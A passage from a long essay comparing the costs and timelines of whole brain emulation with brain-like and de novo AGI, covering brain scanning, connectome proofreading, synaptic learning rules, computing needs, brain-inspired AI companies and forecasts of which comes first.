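If maps reveal little about learning, a human connectome could exist well before anyone understands the brain's algorithms. Emulation would then have a chance to arrive first, since the scan would already be done. The timing of the map is uncertain. In 2023 Byrnes had a vague impression that it wasn't crazy to hope for human connectomes in the 2030s. By 2026 he was talking about a bare-bones connectome in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money was short or the technology proved difficult.

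In the meantime, anyone with the map would have a rough θ but no L. With good models of each type of neuron and synapse, that might be enough to build a frozen emulation. To build one that learns, they would still have to get the update rules from living tissue.

The proposed atlas of plasticity rules would be a form of component-level understanding, so a team with both the atlas and a human connectome could try Robin Hanson's approach. But other people could use the atlas without a connectome, by putting the same rules into a generic model of cortex, making it as large as they liked, and seeing whether it learned.

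## What would it take to scan and run a human brain?

Trying Hanson's approach on a person would require a map of the person's brain, the rules by which neurons and synapses change, and a computer that could run the result. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the cost of all three. Its author seems to be Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, since the news aggregator PulseAugur gives the author's LessWrong username as djbinder. According to his staff page, *Damon Binder*, he has a doctorate in physics and previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap.

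Binder relied heavily on the AI model Claude for the calculations, and they are rough. But anyone can check most of them with simple arithmetic, and other people have estimated some of the same quantities.

### Slicing a brain or swelling it

Light microscopes normally can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, and many structures in a neuron are 10 to 20 times smaller than that. Electron microscopes can show them because they use a beam of electrons instead of light. But the process is slow, because technicians have to cut the tissue into slices 30 to 45 nanometres thick and the microscope has to scan every slice. The fastest machines use 61 or 91 beams at once.

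According to Binder, the best of these machines record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. With voxels 10 nanometres across, the time for one microscope at the higher speed is

5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 80 years. Binder gives the same figure, 80 microscope-years, but describes it as the result of a scan in which 20 microscopes "took roughly four years". No such scan has taken place. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is still a cubic millimetre, so the figure has to be a projection. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, which brings the total to roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

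Other projections are less optimistic. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* projects that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the 91-beam microscopes, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) compares three recent electron microscopy projects and estimates that the fastest, by Zheng and colleagues, would need about 140 microscope-years for a mouse brain. That estimate seems to assume that the microscopes never stop. Zheng and colleagues expected four microscopes, running 65 per cent of the time, to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 200 microscope-years.

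Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that it can be imaged with a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the polymer swell and pull the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue becomes 16 times as long in every direction, the microscope can resolve details 16 times smaller. With this method, called LICONN, Tavakoli and colleagues imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace the neurons. At that speed, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years.

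Binder thinks better optics could greatly shorten this. A microscope called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many as Tavakoli and colleagues managed. That speedup would cut the 900,000 to about 16,000. But nobody has combined the two methods. ExA-SPIM has imaged tissue expanded three or four times, at a resolution more than ten times too coarse for tracing every neuron. Collins and colleagues also warn that expansion can distort tissue over long distances, and that the swollen gel may tear when handled. A human brain expanded 24 times would be more than 3.5 metres long, so it would have to go through the microscope in pieces.

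Estimates of the microscope-years needed to image one brain vary widely. An asterisk marks a figure scaled by brain volume from the original estimate.

| Method | Source | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, at a speed achieved on human cortex | Collins and colleagues | 438 | 1,050,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* | 200–250 | 480,000–600,000* |
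| Electron microscopy, Zheng and colleagues' design | Collins and colleagues | 140 | 333,000 |
| Electron microscopy, multi-beam | Binder | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, current | Binder | 370* | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, faster optics | Binder | 7* | 16,000 |

Using more microscopes would shorten the calendar time. To finish 190,000 microscope-years of electron microscopy in four years, a team would need about 48,000 machines. Binder estimates that each would cost $0.5 million to $10 million, plus about as much again for maintenance. The total would be between $50 billion and nearly $1 trillion, and Binder's own figure is on the order of $100 billion. The optimistic version of expansion microscopy would be far cheaper. It would use 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each, for a total of $4 billion, and could finish in a year. It would also need 1,000 to 2,000 people, or the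 equivalent in robots, to prepare the tissue.

Expansion microscopy is cheaper than electron microscopy and also provides more information. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but can't distinguish one type of receptor protein from another. Expanded tissue can be stained with fluorescent antibodies that stick to particular proteins, four to six kinds in each round of imaging and about 20 kinds over several rounds. But each round requires imaging the whole brain again, so the roughly four rounds needed for 20 proteins would raise the total from 16,000 microscope-years to 64,000. Schons worries that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of such markers. At five per round, 200 markers would take 40 rounds, which would bring expansion microscopy back to more than 600,000 microscope-years, even if the tissue could survive that much washing and staining.

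These totals don't allow for mistakes. Since nobody could repeat a bad scan on the same brain, Binder expects any sensible team to scan and emulate at least one whole mouse first, and probably several.

The images would be hard to store too. At 10 nanometres a voxel and two bytes each, a human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes. Collins and colleagues assumed coarser voxels and one byte each, and got 206 million terabytes, which would cost about 2.3 billion dollars to store at the 2023 price of 11 dollars a terabyte. Software can already compress such images up to 128 times without making neurons much harder to trace, and a scanning team could discard most of the images once it had mapped the brain. Binder estimates that 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each would take up only 2,000 terabytes, roughly a millionth of the raw data at 10 nanometres.

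### From images to a map

Until recently, imaging looked like the cheap part of mapping a brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for a mouse brain, which Schons summarises. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost 200 to 300 million dollars. Proofreading the map would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars, and the whole project might take 17 years. For 70 million neurons, that is 100 to 300 dollars of proofreading per neuron, which may have been optimistic. Schons puts the current price for rodents at about 1,000 dollars per neuron, since a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to check, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

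Binder makes a similar estimate for humans. When Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped a piece of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they proofread. For 86 billion neurons, that would come to

3.5 × 86 billion ≈ 300 billion hours.

This is about 150 million years of full-time work. The estimate may be too high, because about 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. Its neurons must be much smaller on average than those in the cortex, and may be quicker to check. But even checking the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take 56 billion hours.

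Software has since lowered the estimated cost of proofreading a mouse brain. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which traces neurons and then checks its own work. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already verified. Before the software joins two fragments, the network scores whether the result is biologically plausible, and the software rejects joins with bad scores. According to Schons, this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Dividing Wellcome's $7 to $21 billion by 80 gives about $90 to $260 million, close to the cost of imaging. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also concludes that the latest software has made proofreading and imaging costs comparable, at least for volumes of about a cubic millimetre.

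Another tool, RoboEM, corrects tracing errors at an estimated 1/400 of the cost of paying people to do it and makes about as many mistakes as they did, according to Collins and colleagues.

An 80-fold reduction isn't nearly enough for a human brain. It would cut 300 billion hours to a little under 4 billion, enough to keep almost two million people busy for a year. A human map therefore requires software that hardly ever needs help. Many experts think proofreading is close to being solved, according to Schons, and progress over the past few years makes that believable. But nobody has yet tested such software on anything the size of a mouse brain.

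The nonprofit E11 Bio instead makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to carry genes for 18 distinctive proteins into a mouse's brain. Each neuron makes its own combination of the proteins, a kind of barcode that lets software match two fragments of a neuron even when there is a gap between them. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. This could help a great deal with a mouse, but emulating a particular person this way would require infecting nearly all of their neurons with the viruses while they were alive.

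Schons has estimated the cost of mapping a whole human brain. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and now costs about $100 in small animals. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the cost in mice at more than $1,000. At $1,000 per neuron, a human brain would cost $86 trillion to map. To map one for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. In the later essay, Schons assumes that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic and expects the first mouse map to cost a few hundred million dollars. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each one after that, because the microscopes would already be paid for.

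The essay also gives an optimistic budget of tens of billions for the first human emulation, which is less than its own price for the map. Both figures could be right if equipment gets cheaper by then, since the price of the map assumes today's costs for microscopes and storage. Schons says the emulation could easily cost ten times as much.

### Learning how a synapse changes

A map without rules for how it changes would produce at best a frozen emulation. The rules for the shortest timescales are in good shape. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have described how a neuron's voltage V changes with equations of the form

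C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ),

where C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge and I is the incoming current. Each type of ion channel k has a conductance gₖ, which depends on the voltage and on how many channels are open, and pulls the voltage towards its own resting point Eₖ. Laboratories have tested such equations for decades, by injecting current into living neurons and comparing the spikes. Researchers can use small animals with complete connectomes to find out how finely a model has to divide up a neuron's branches.

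Neuroscientists understand changes over hours and days much less well. When a synapse strengthens permanently, the cell runs long chains of chemical reactions, switches genes on and off and makes new proteins. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect the result. Neuroscientists have equations for long-term learning, but Binder notes that the equations were fitted to particular laboratory experiments and omit most of these influences. Nobody knows whether they still work for the irregular signals a neuron receives in ordinary life.

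Binder suspects that errors in the slow rules would matter more than errors in the fast ones. The evidence is that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while a sleepless night or a sedative can badly impair memory. The comparison is loose, because losing part of a brain isn't much like having every neuron slightly wrong, and a small error in how neurons excite each other could spread through the whole network.

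The slow rules are also very hard to observe. To learn one, a researcher would like to measure a synapse, let the animal live for a day, and measure the same synapse again. But the microscopes that show a synapse in full detail only work on dead tissue, so the researcher can measure it only once. Microscopes for living brains resolve only about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is too coarse. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

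The remaining option is to use a great many neurons and measure each one once. Binder describes a table in which every row records a neuron's type, its state, the inputs it received, and its new state after some length of time. To fill in a row, a laboratory would grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it at a chosen moment and examine its molecules. At 30 to 100 dollars a measurement,

- 10⁶ measurements would cost about 100 million dollars,
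- 10⁸ measurements would cost 5 to 10 billion dollars, more than the cheapest estimate for the scan.

Nobody knows how many measurements the table would need. Working out a classic learning rule for one type of synapse took roughly 100 recordings, and detailed models of a single chemical pathway have taken 1,000 to 10,000 measurements. The human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. If there were 1,000 types and each needed 1,000 measurements, the total would be a million.

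Scanning and running a brain could take far more measurements if the way a neuron learns depends on context. Suppose that ten chemical signals might affect this learning, and that each can be present or absent. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so testing each one once in 1,000 types of neuron would take about a million measurements, without varying the timing or repeating any experiment. Timing could quickly add to that total, since some neurons, in Byrnes's example, respond to something the animal tasted hours earlier. Researchers could skip many of these measurements if they worked out which combinations matter, but to do that they might need to know what the neurons are for.

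Simulating the molecules would avoid destroying the neurons and would show every step of a change instead of just the end, but it takes a lot of computing time. Bartol and colleagues simulated one set of reactions in the spine of a single synapse, and ten seconds of simulated time took about 2,400 hours of processor time. Long-term learning involves many more reactions and takes minutes or hours. Binder estimates that each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

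Still, a few billion dollars is not an absurd price for something researchers might have to do only once. Binder thinks people differ mostly in their wiring, so the same rules, with adjustments, would work for many emulations. If a table like this worked, it would give emulators the component-level understanding that Hanson says is enough. The bigger risk is that they would pay for 100 million measurements and find they had left out something that matters.

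### Why the computer runs out of memory

The starting point for the computing estimate is a fairly detailed model from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. In operations per second, it requires

- neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷
- synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The total rounds to 1.4 × 10¹⁹, because the synapses account for 98 per cent of it. Binder converts this into a number of H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 is fastest at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which suits language models but not brains, where each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. For this kind of work it manages about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the model would need

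1.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 209,000 chips.

Even these couldn't run it in real time, because they couldn't read the data from memory fast enough. Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, and reading 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes every second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so this would take about nine million H100s.

Fortunately, most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so in nearly every step nothing happens at a given synapse except that its variables fade a little. They fade according to a simple formula,

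x(t) = x(0) e^(−t/τ),

where τ sets the speed. A program can therefore leave a synapse alone until the next spike arrives and then calculate its current state in one go. If neurons fire once a second, this costs about 100 operations a second for each synapse instead of 80,000. The whole simulation speeds up by less than that, by 10 to 50 times in Binder's estimate, because neurons still need constant updating and chips are slow at looking up data scattered around their memory. After adding long-term learning and storing some numbers less precisely, Binder ends up with about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or roughly 5,000 chips.

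But the team would still have to buy far more than 5,000. A synapse that does nothing for most of a second needs no computation in that time, but the computer still has to store its strength, its connections and its recent history. With learning included, Binder estimates 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

3.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 44,000 chips.

At about $2 per chip per hour, running the emulation costs roughly $80,000 an hour. Binder thinks this might fall to between $20,000 and $40,000 if programmers could delete the weakest half or more of the synapses, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work without them. Even $40,000 an hour is about $350 million a year to emulate one person. Learning accounts for much of the cost. An emulation that couldn't learn would need only about 10 bytes per synapse at the lower precision, and would fit on about 21,000 chips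 with all its synapses intact.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* mentions a newer chip with more memory, 288 gigabytes, and about 12,000 of those could store the same emulation. Some AI data centres are already bigger than that, so computers are probably the least serious of the three obstacles.

However, they may run an emulation much more slowly than these figures suggest. Binder thinks an emulation could run at up to five times the speed of a real brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 chips, at a 120th of real speed. Schons explains that the chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from each other. The researchers had also cut the number of synapses and guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. Better hardware and programming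 should help, but a working emulation would have more complicated neurons and many more synapses than this simulation.

### Which of these costs does brain-like AGI share?

Someone building brain-like AGI could skip the most expensive steps. They wouldn't be copying a particular person's brain, so they wouldn't need 16,000 microscopes or software that can trace 86 billion neurons without human help.

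AGI builders do share at least part of the problem of the update rules. They need to find out how the brain learns, and the slow changes in synapses that are so hard to observe may be an important part of that. But any rule that learns well will do for them, so they don't need a separate one for each type of neuron in each chemical state, and they can test a rule by running it. If emulators paid for a table of 100 million measurements and published it, AGI builders could use it for free.

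Brain-like AGI would probably need a much smaller computer. In 2020, the researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate was that matching what the brain does, without copying how it does it, would take 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is 14,000 times less than the detailed model requires, and 600 times less than Binder's more efficient version. About 15 H100s could supply it, or a single one if the brain's algorithms suit dense multiplication. Byrnes more cautiously guesses that running the algorithms directly would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100. Nobody has a working program that could test either figure.

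Carlsmith's figure also counts only operations, and memory could again be the tighter limit. The human cortex has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, and storing one two-byte number for each would take about 4,100 H100s. An AGI might need far fewer chips. According to Schons, the largest AI models of late 2025 had on the order of a trillion adjustable numbers, which would fit on 25 H100s at two bytes each.

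The builders of a brain-like AGI would also have to pay to train it. Suppose it needed 20 years of experience, like a person. On 15 chips at 2 dollars an hour each, the computing would cost about 5 million dollars, enough to run an emulation for less than six days at 40,000 dollars an hour. On 4,100 chips it would cost about 1.4 billion dollars, still less than the lowest estimate for a human scan. The builders would probably also have to pay for many failed attempts, and 20 years of training would be a serious delay unless they could run the system faster than a brain.

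## How close is AGI, and what do forecasts say about the order?

Cheap training won't help researchers build brain-like AGI until they have an algorithm to train, and they don't have one yet. De novo AI, emulation's other rival, is much further along.

### What de novo AI still lacks

In late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Developers built these systems without a map of a brain. AI also has far more funding than brain emulation. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend more than 650 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. Schons estimates that a few hundred researchers worldwide work on brain emulation.

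People who look to the brain for ideas still see large gaps in current AI. Jed McCaleb co-founded Astera, a research institute with its own AGI programme. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) wrote that current AI can't learn continuously from experience as people do, and needs massive datasets for tasks that people learn from a few examples. McCaleb added that it performs poorly in situations unlike its training data and can't maintain a goal over a long, complex series of actions.

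The complaint about long series of actions is weaker now that agents can do a day's work on a piece of software, which requires keeping track of what the work is for. The complaint about continual learning is more serious. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. It can keep notes and read them later, but the experience doesn't change the network itself, so in this respect it is a bit like a frozen emulation. McCaleb has a reason to emphasise these gaps, because Astera's programme exists to fill them. Engineers may also fill them without help from neuroscience.

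Randal Koene's *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024) starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who estimated that the effective computing power behind the best AI systems would grow about 100,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner thought this growth couldn't last much beyond the early 2030s, because by then a single computing cluster might cost a trillion dollars and spending could hardly rise faster than the economy. He concluded that AGI would most likely arrive around the end of the 2020s, and that if it didn't, it might be a long way off. Koene argues that if AGI is delayed, it will depend on new ideas that "may very well have to come from the human brain", so emulation research is a sensible hedge.

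The hedge looks less valuable than it did in 2024, because progress in de novo AI hasn't stalled. Koene, a leading supporter of emulation, says the benefit is that emulation research would uncover algorithms for AGI, but this spillover is what leads other people to expect brain-like AGI first.

### The companies looking for the brain's algorithm

Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who created Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025. The company raised 500 million dollars in a funding round that valued it at 2.5 billion dollars. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired, Bezos provided about a fifth of the money.

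Flourish wants to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it to build much more efficient AI (Chowdhry, *Flourish*). Efficiency is its main selling point. The company says one server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and hopes to cut AI's consumption by more than a factor of ten. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may be important processing units in the cortex. SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, the company hopes to run a continuously learning model on consumer devices.

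The Next Web reports that Flourish intends to turn what it learns from wiring maps into algorithms, not chips. According to the article, such maps have shown, for example, that most neurons don't connect to most others and that a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold. Engineers might save a lot of energy by imitating both, but neither explains how a brain learns. Mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex described earlier didn't explain that either, so Flourish will probably need its other experiments more than its microscopes. Flourish hadn't shown a working model, a benchmark result or a product when it was raising the money.

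In December 2025, Astera (2025) committed more than 600 million dollars over ten years to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces and objects. Tsao's team hypothesises that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words and grammar. The team will first record large numbers of neurons while an animal sees and does many different things, and try to work out the neural code. It will then write patterns of activity into the brain and check whether the animal's perception changes as the code predicts.

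That is a much stronger test than looking for patterns in recordings, because a wrong code should produce the wrong perceptions. But it mainly tests how the brain represents things. Someone could learn how a monkey's brain represents a face without learning how the monkey came to recognise faces, which would probably be more useful for AGI. Astera calls the idea a hypothesis and says "we don't yet understand how" the brain does the things it does well, such as learning from sparse data.

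The results are supposed to feed into a separate group at Astera that builds AI. In February 2026 Dileep George left Google DeepMind to lead it, and McCaleb announced over a billion dollars of support for the coming decade. At Vicarious, George had developed brain-inspired vision algorithms that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text websites use to keep out bots, from about as few examples as a person would need. Ideas from the brain can therefore help with a narrow problem, but neither Astera nor Flourish has shown that anyone can extract a general learning algorithm from it.

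Still, the argument that brain-like AGI will come first ends with the premise that someone will use the knowledge to build AGI, and both projects make that premise look safe. Astera also supports the fourth premise, that the knowledge will spread, because McCaleb promises open science and thinks distributed work serves AGI better than "locking insights away". Flourish may well keep its discoveries to itself, but that wouldn't help emulation come first, because Flourish would still be using them to build brain-like AGI.

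If Flourish's schedule were right, emulation would be in a very weak position. Suppose that researchers understood the brain's algorithms by 2031, so that U = 2031, and that the first adequate scan of a human brain came in 2040, the earliest of Byrnes's recent guesses for a bare-bones connectome. The condition for emulation to come first would then be

(2040 − 2031) + v < a,

so turning the algorithms into AGI would have to take more than nine years, plus however long it took to build and validate the emulation. With 500 million dollars and an industry full of people who know how to train large networks, it's hard to see why it would. But startups often miss their own deadlines, and a five-year estimate for an unsolved scientific problem is little more than a hope. If the discovery took thirty years instead, the scan might be ready first and the wait would disappear.

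### When do forecasters expect emulation?

Few people have put dates on human emulation. The most detailed attempt is *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) by Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects its users' predictions in *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). People also bet play money in two small markets, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* and *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* The forecasters don't all mean the same thing by emulation.

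| Forecaster | Forecast | What counts as emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Median 2064, with a 50% chance of 2053–2080, if it ever arrives | A model made by scanning a human brain, with a one-to-one match to that brain's functions |
| Byrnes, 2021 | About 100 years away | A copy of a particular person, including memories and motives |
| Metaculus, 2025 | November 2073, with a range of 2042–2207 | A human brain emulated "in full" |
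| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain, not a particular person |
| *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* | 38% | A scanned brain whose emulation appears to behave like a human brain |
| *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* | 80% | An upload that over 75% of philosophers of mind accept as the same person |

Sandberg wrote a program that generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, emulation arrives at

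T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience),

which is when the slowest of the three technologies is ready. To get the hardware date, the program picks a level of detail, usually close to the one that the roadmap's 2007 workshop favoured, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. It then works out when that budget will buy enough computing power. Serious work on scanning and interpretation starts at a random time in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning takes about ten years from then, give or take ten. The neuroscience has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

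This model resembles the left-hand side of the inequality, max(U, S) + v, but it adds computing power and includes validation in the neuroscience. It has no right-hand side because it leaves out AGI, so it can't be used on its own to predict which comes first.

Sandberg's median of 2064 also excludes the fifth of futures in which computers never become powerful enough, though people sometimes omit this condition. Counting all the futures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. With older data on computer prices, more than half of the futures failed for this reason, and the median for the rest was five years earlier. Sandberg warns against treating these failure rates as serious probabilities. Robin Hanson's main complaint about an early version of the model was that the price of computing hit a floor too soon, and Sandberg later added a variant without a floor.

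Computing power arrived last in 56 per cent of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in only 8 per cent. The order now looks close to the reverse, since some data centres may already be big enough to run an emulation if a moderately detailed brain model is enough. In the paper's simulations, futures held up by scanning or neuroscience tend to reach emulation sooner than those held up by hardware, so updating the computing figures might well give an earlier median. But the paper describes its inputs as "the author's own guesses", and the new median would depend even more on the guess about neuroscience, which Sandberg thinks there is probably no way to estimate. By the time anyone knows which past projects the neuroscience resembles, it will be too late for that knowledge to be useful.

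Schons bases the forecast on what each stage would require. Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The latest of these dates is in the late 2090s, so the forecast is closer to Sandberg's than the optimistic dates suggest. Schons is also forecasting something easier, a generic human brain that doesn't need any particular person's memories.

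Byrnes made his estimate in passing in 2021 and followed it with "although really who knows". It is still useful because it is the only forecast in the table that directly compares whole brain emulation with brain-like AGI. In the same remark, he said he didn't expect anyone to understand the brain and build AGI with similar algorithms within five years, but he wouldn't rule it out in 20 or 30.

The play-money markets deserve the least weight. Traders had staked less in total on the 2053 question than the 1,000 units every new user gets free. The 80 per cent for 2100 is also oddly high for such a strict test. A commenter on that market questioned letting philosophers of mind decide the matter.

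Most forecasts put AGI much earlier than whole brain emulation. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, many researchers expect AGI before 2050 or even 2030, though Hanson, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and some of the AI researchers in a survey by AI Impacts think it may take more than a century. Damon Binder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

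Sandberg's model gives emulation a 2.4 per cent chance of arriving before 2040, or 10 per cent with the older data, assuming it arrives eventually. So even if AGI took until 2040, which is later than Binder thinks likely, emulation would have only a small chance of arriving first. Schons's most optimistic date for emulating a human brain is after 2040.

### Is there really a consensus?

AISafety.info writes that "researchers tend to believe the first AGI will not be produced via WBE", but it cites no survey on that question. The AI Impacts survey it mentions covers when AGI will arrive, not whether emulation will come first. The page supports its claim with the spillover argument, using the analogy of someone in 1900 wondering whether the first flying machine would flap its wings. Studying birds would help with both designs, and anyone with a mostly working mechanical bird could adapt it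 into a simpler fixed-wing aeroplane. The analogy is a good illustration of why emulation might not come first, but it isn't evidence of what researchers think.

No one appears to have surveyed neuroscientists, or anyone else, on whether emulation or brain-like AGI will come first. The informal polls mentioned earlier were about how detailed an emulation would have to be and whether it would make AGI safer.

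The closest thing to a forecast of the order is the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016). In October 2025, the forecast was 1 per cent, based on 434 forecasters, far more than the handful of people who have written about the order.

However, the Metaculus question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* covers a race between emulation and all other digital systems, including descendants of today's language models as well as brain-like AGI. It resolves yes if someone creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)" emulated human, based on simulating the connectome, before any other digital system matches most or all core human mental abilities. Someone could think that emulation will easily beat brain-like AGI and still answer 1 per cent, because they expect de novo AI to beat both.

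The rules also leave out some of the futures in which emulation has a better chance of coming first. If neither technology exists by 2060, Metaculus will count the question as ambiguous and ignore everyone's forecasts. The 1 per cent forecast therefore covers only futures in which at least one of them arrives by then. In Sandberg's model, more than half of the futures that reach emulation do so after 2060.

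*Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* gives a 38 per cent chance of uploading in a world without AGI. If both this figure and the 1 per cent chance of emulation coming first were right, the chance of getting to 2053 without AGI would have to be below 3 per cent, because 0.38 × 0.03 is already more than 0.01. Neither figure is reliable enough to support that conclusion. But the gap between them does show that the disagreement is about how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who thinks emulation could arrive by the middle of the century may still give it almost no chance of being first if they think AGI is close.

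People who have written about emulation in connection with AI risk mostly seem to expect little overlap between the dates for AGI and emulation. Binder says this seems to be "the belief of everyone who's thought about this", but Hanson, who has thought about it as much as anyone, doesn't share it. The writers on AI risk read one another, as the history of the spillover argument showed, and people further from the debate read them too. For example, one commenter on the 2053 market, who had published on emulation, had become "a lot more pessimistic" about its arriving before AGI and recommended a piece by Byrnes to explain why.

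The claim that most analysts expect brain-like AGI before whole brain emulation fairly describes a small group of writers, many of whom learned the argument from each other, but it would be misleading about neuroscientists. The evidence that AGI of any kind will come first is better, because 434 forecasters have considered the question and de novo AI has made so much visible progress.

Hanson is the best-known dissenter. As of 2024, according to AISafety.info, he expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI, and guessed that emulation would be available within a century. He disputes that emulation requires understanding the brain's algorithms, and he expects de novo AI to take a very long time to reach human level. If he is right about the brain but wrong about AI, emulation might still arrive before brain-like AGI, but it would arrive after de novo AI. In late 2026, his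 view of AI is harder to defend than his view of the brain. An AGI that cost more than a human worker wouldn't refute him, because his prediction is about cheap AGI. But the emulations would have to be cheap too, and at Binder's estimate of tens of thousands of dollars an hour, the first one wouldn't be.

Other dissenters accept much of what Byrnes says about scanning and modelling, but think a neural network could learn to imitate a brain from recordings, without anyone needing to understand or map the brain. The forecasts above provide little evidence about this kind of learned emulation. The Metaculus question on whether emulation or AGI comes first would probably exclude it, because an emulation must be based on the connectome to count.

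### If de novo AI gets there first

If a successor to today's models becomes AGI, Metaculus can resolve its AGI question even though neither whole brain emulation nor brain-like AGI exists yet. Which of those two comes next would then depend on factors that matter less today.

One question is whether anybody would still want brain-like AGI if de novo AGI came first. Part of the current appeal of brain-like AGI is that it might do things other AI can't, such as learn continuously, but de novo AGI could presumably do those things already. Flourish's other selling point, low energy use, might still matter if the new AGI needed a large data centre, since so much money is going into infrastructure that even a modest saving would be valuable. But the AGI might also find ways to make itself more efficient without drawing on the brain. The fifth premise could then fail, and emulation might come before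 brain-like AGI because nobody had bothered to build the latter.

People would still have reasons to want emulations if another kind of AGI came first, because the main reason has nothing to do with AI. Byrnes noted in 2021 that some supporters want digital immortality, in the form of a copy that remembers the same childhood and has the same hopes. The order matters little to them, but a great deal to people who hoped the first AGI would have a trusted person's motives.

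AI could also change the speed of the remaining science. The Transmitter's introduction to *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, suggested that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. Schons doubts that AI will speed up every stage of emulation, because so much of the work is physical. Tissue takes time to preserve and stain, microscopes take time to build, and technicians need years of practice. An AI that was good at theory might work out the brain's algorithms from existing data before the microscopes needed for the scan were built. In the inequality, U would move earlier by more than S, lengthening the gap between knowing the algorithms and having a scan. Better AI could therefore make emulation arrive sooner but also make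 it less likely to arrive before brain-like AGI.

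## Under what conditions could whole brain emulation come first?

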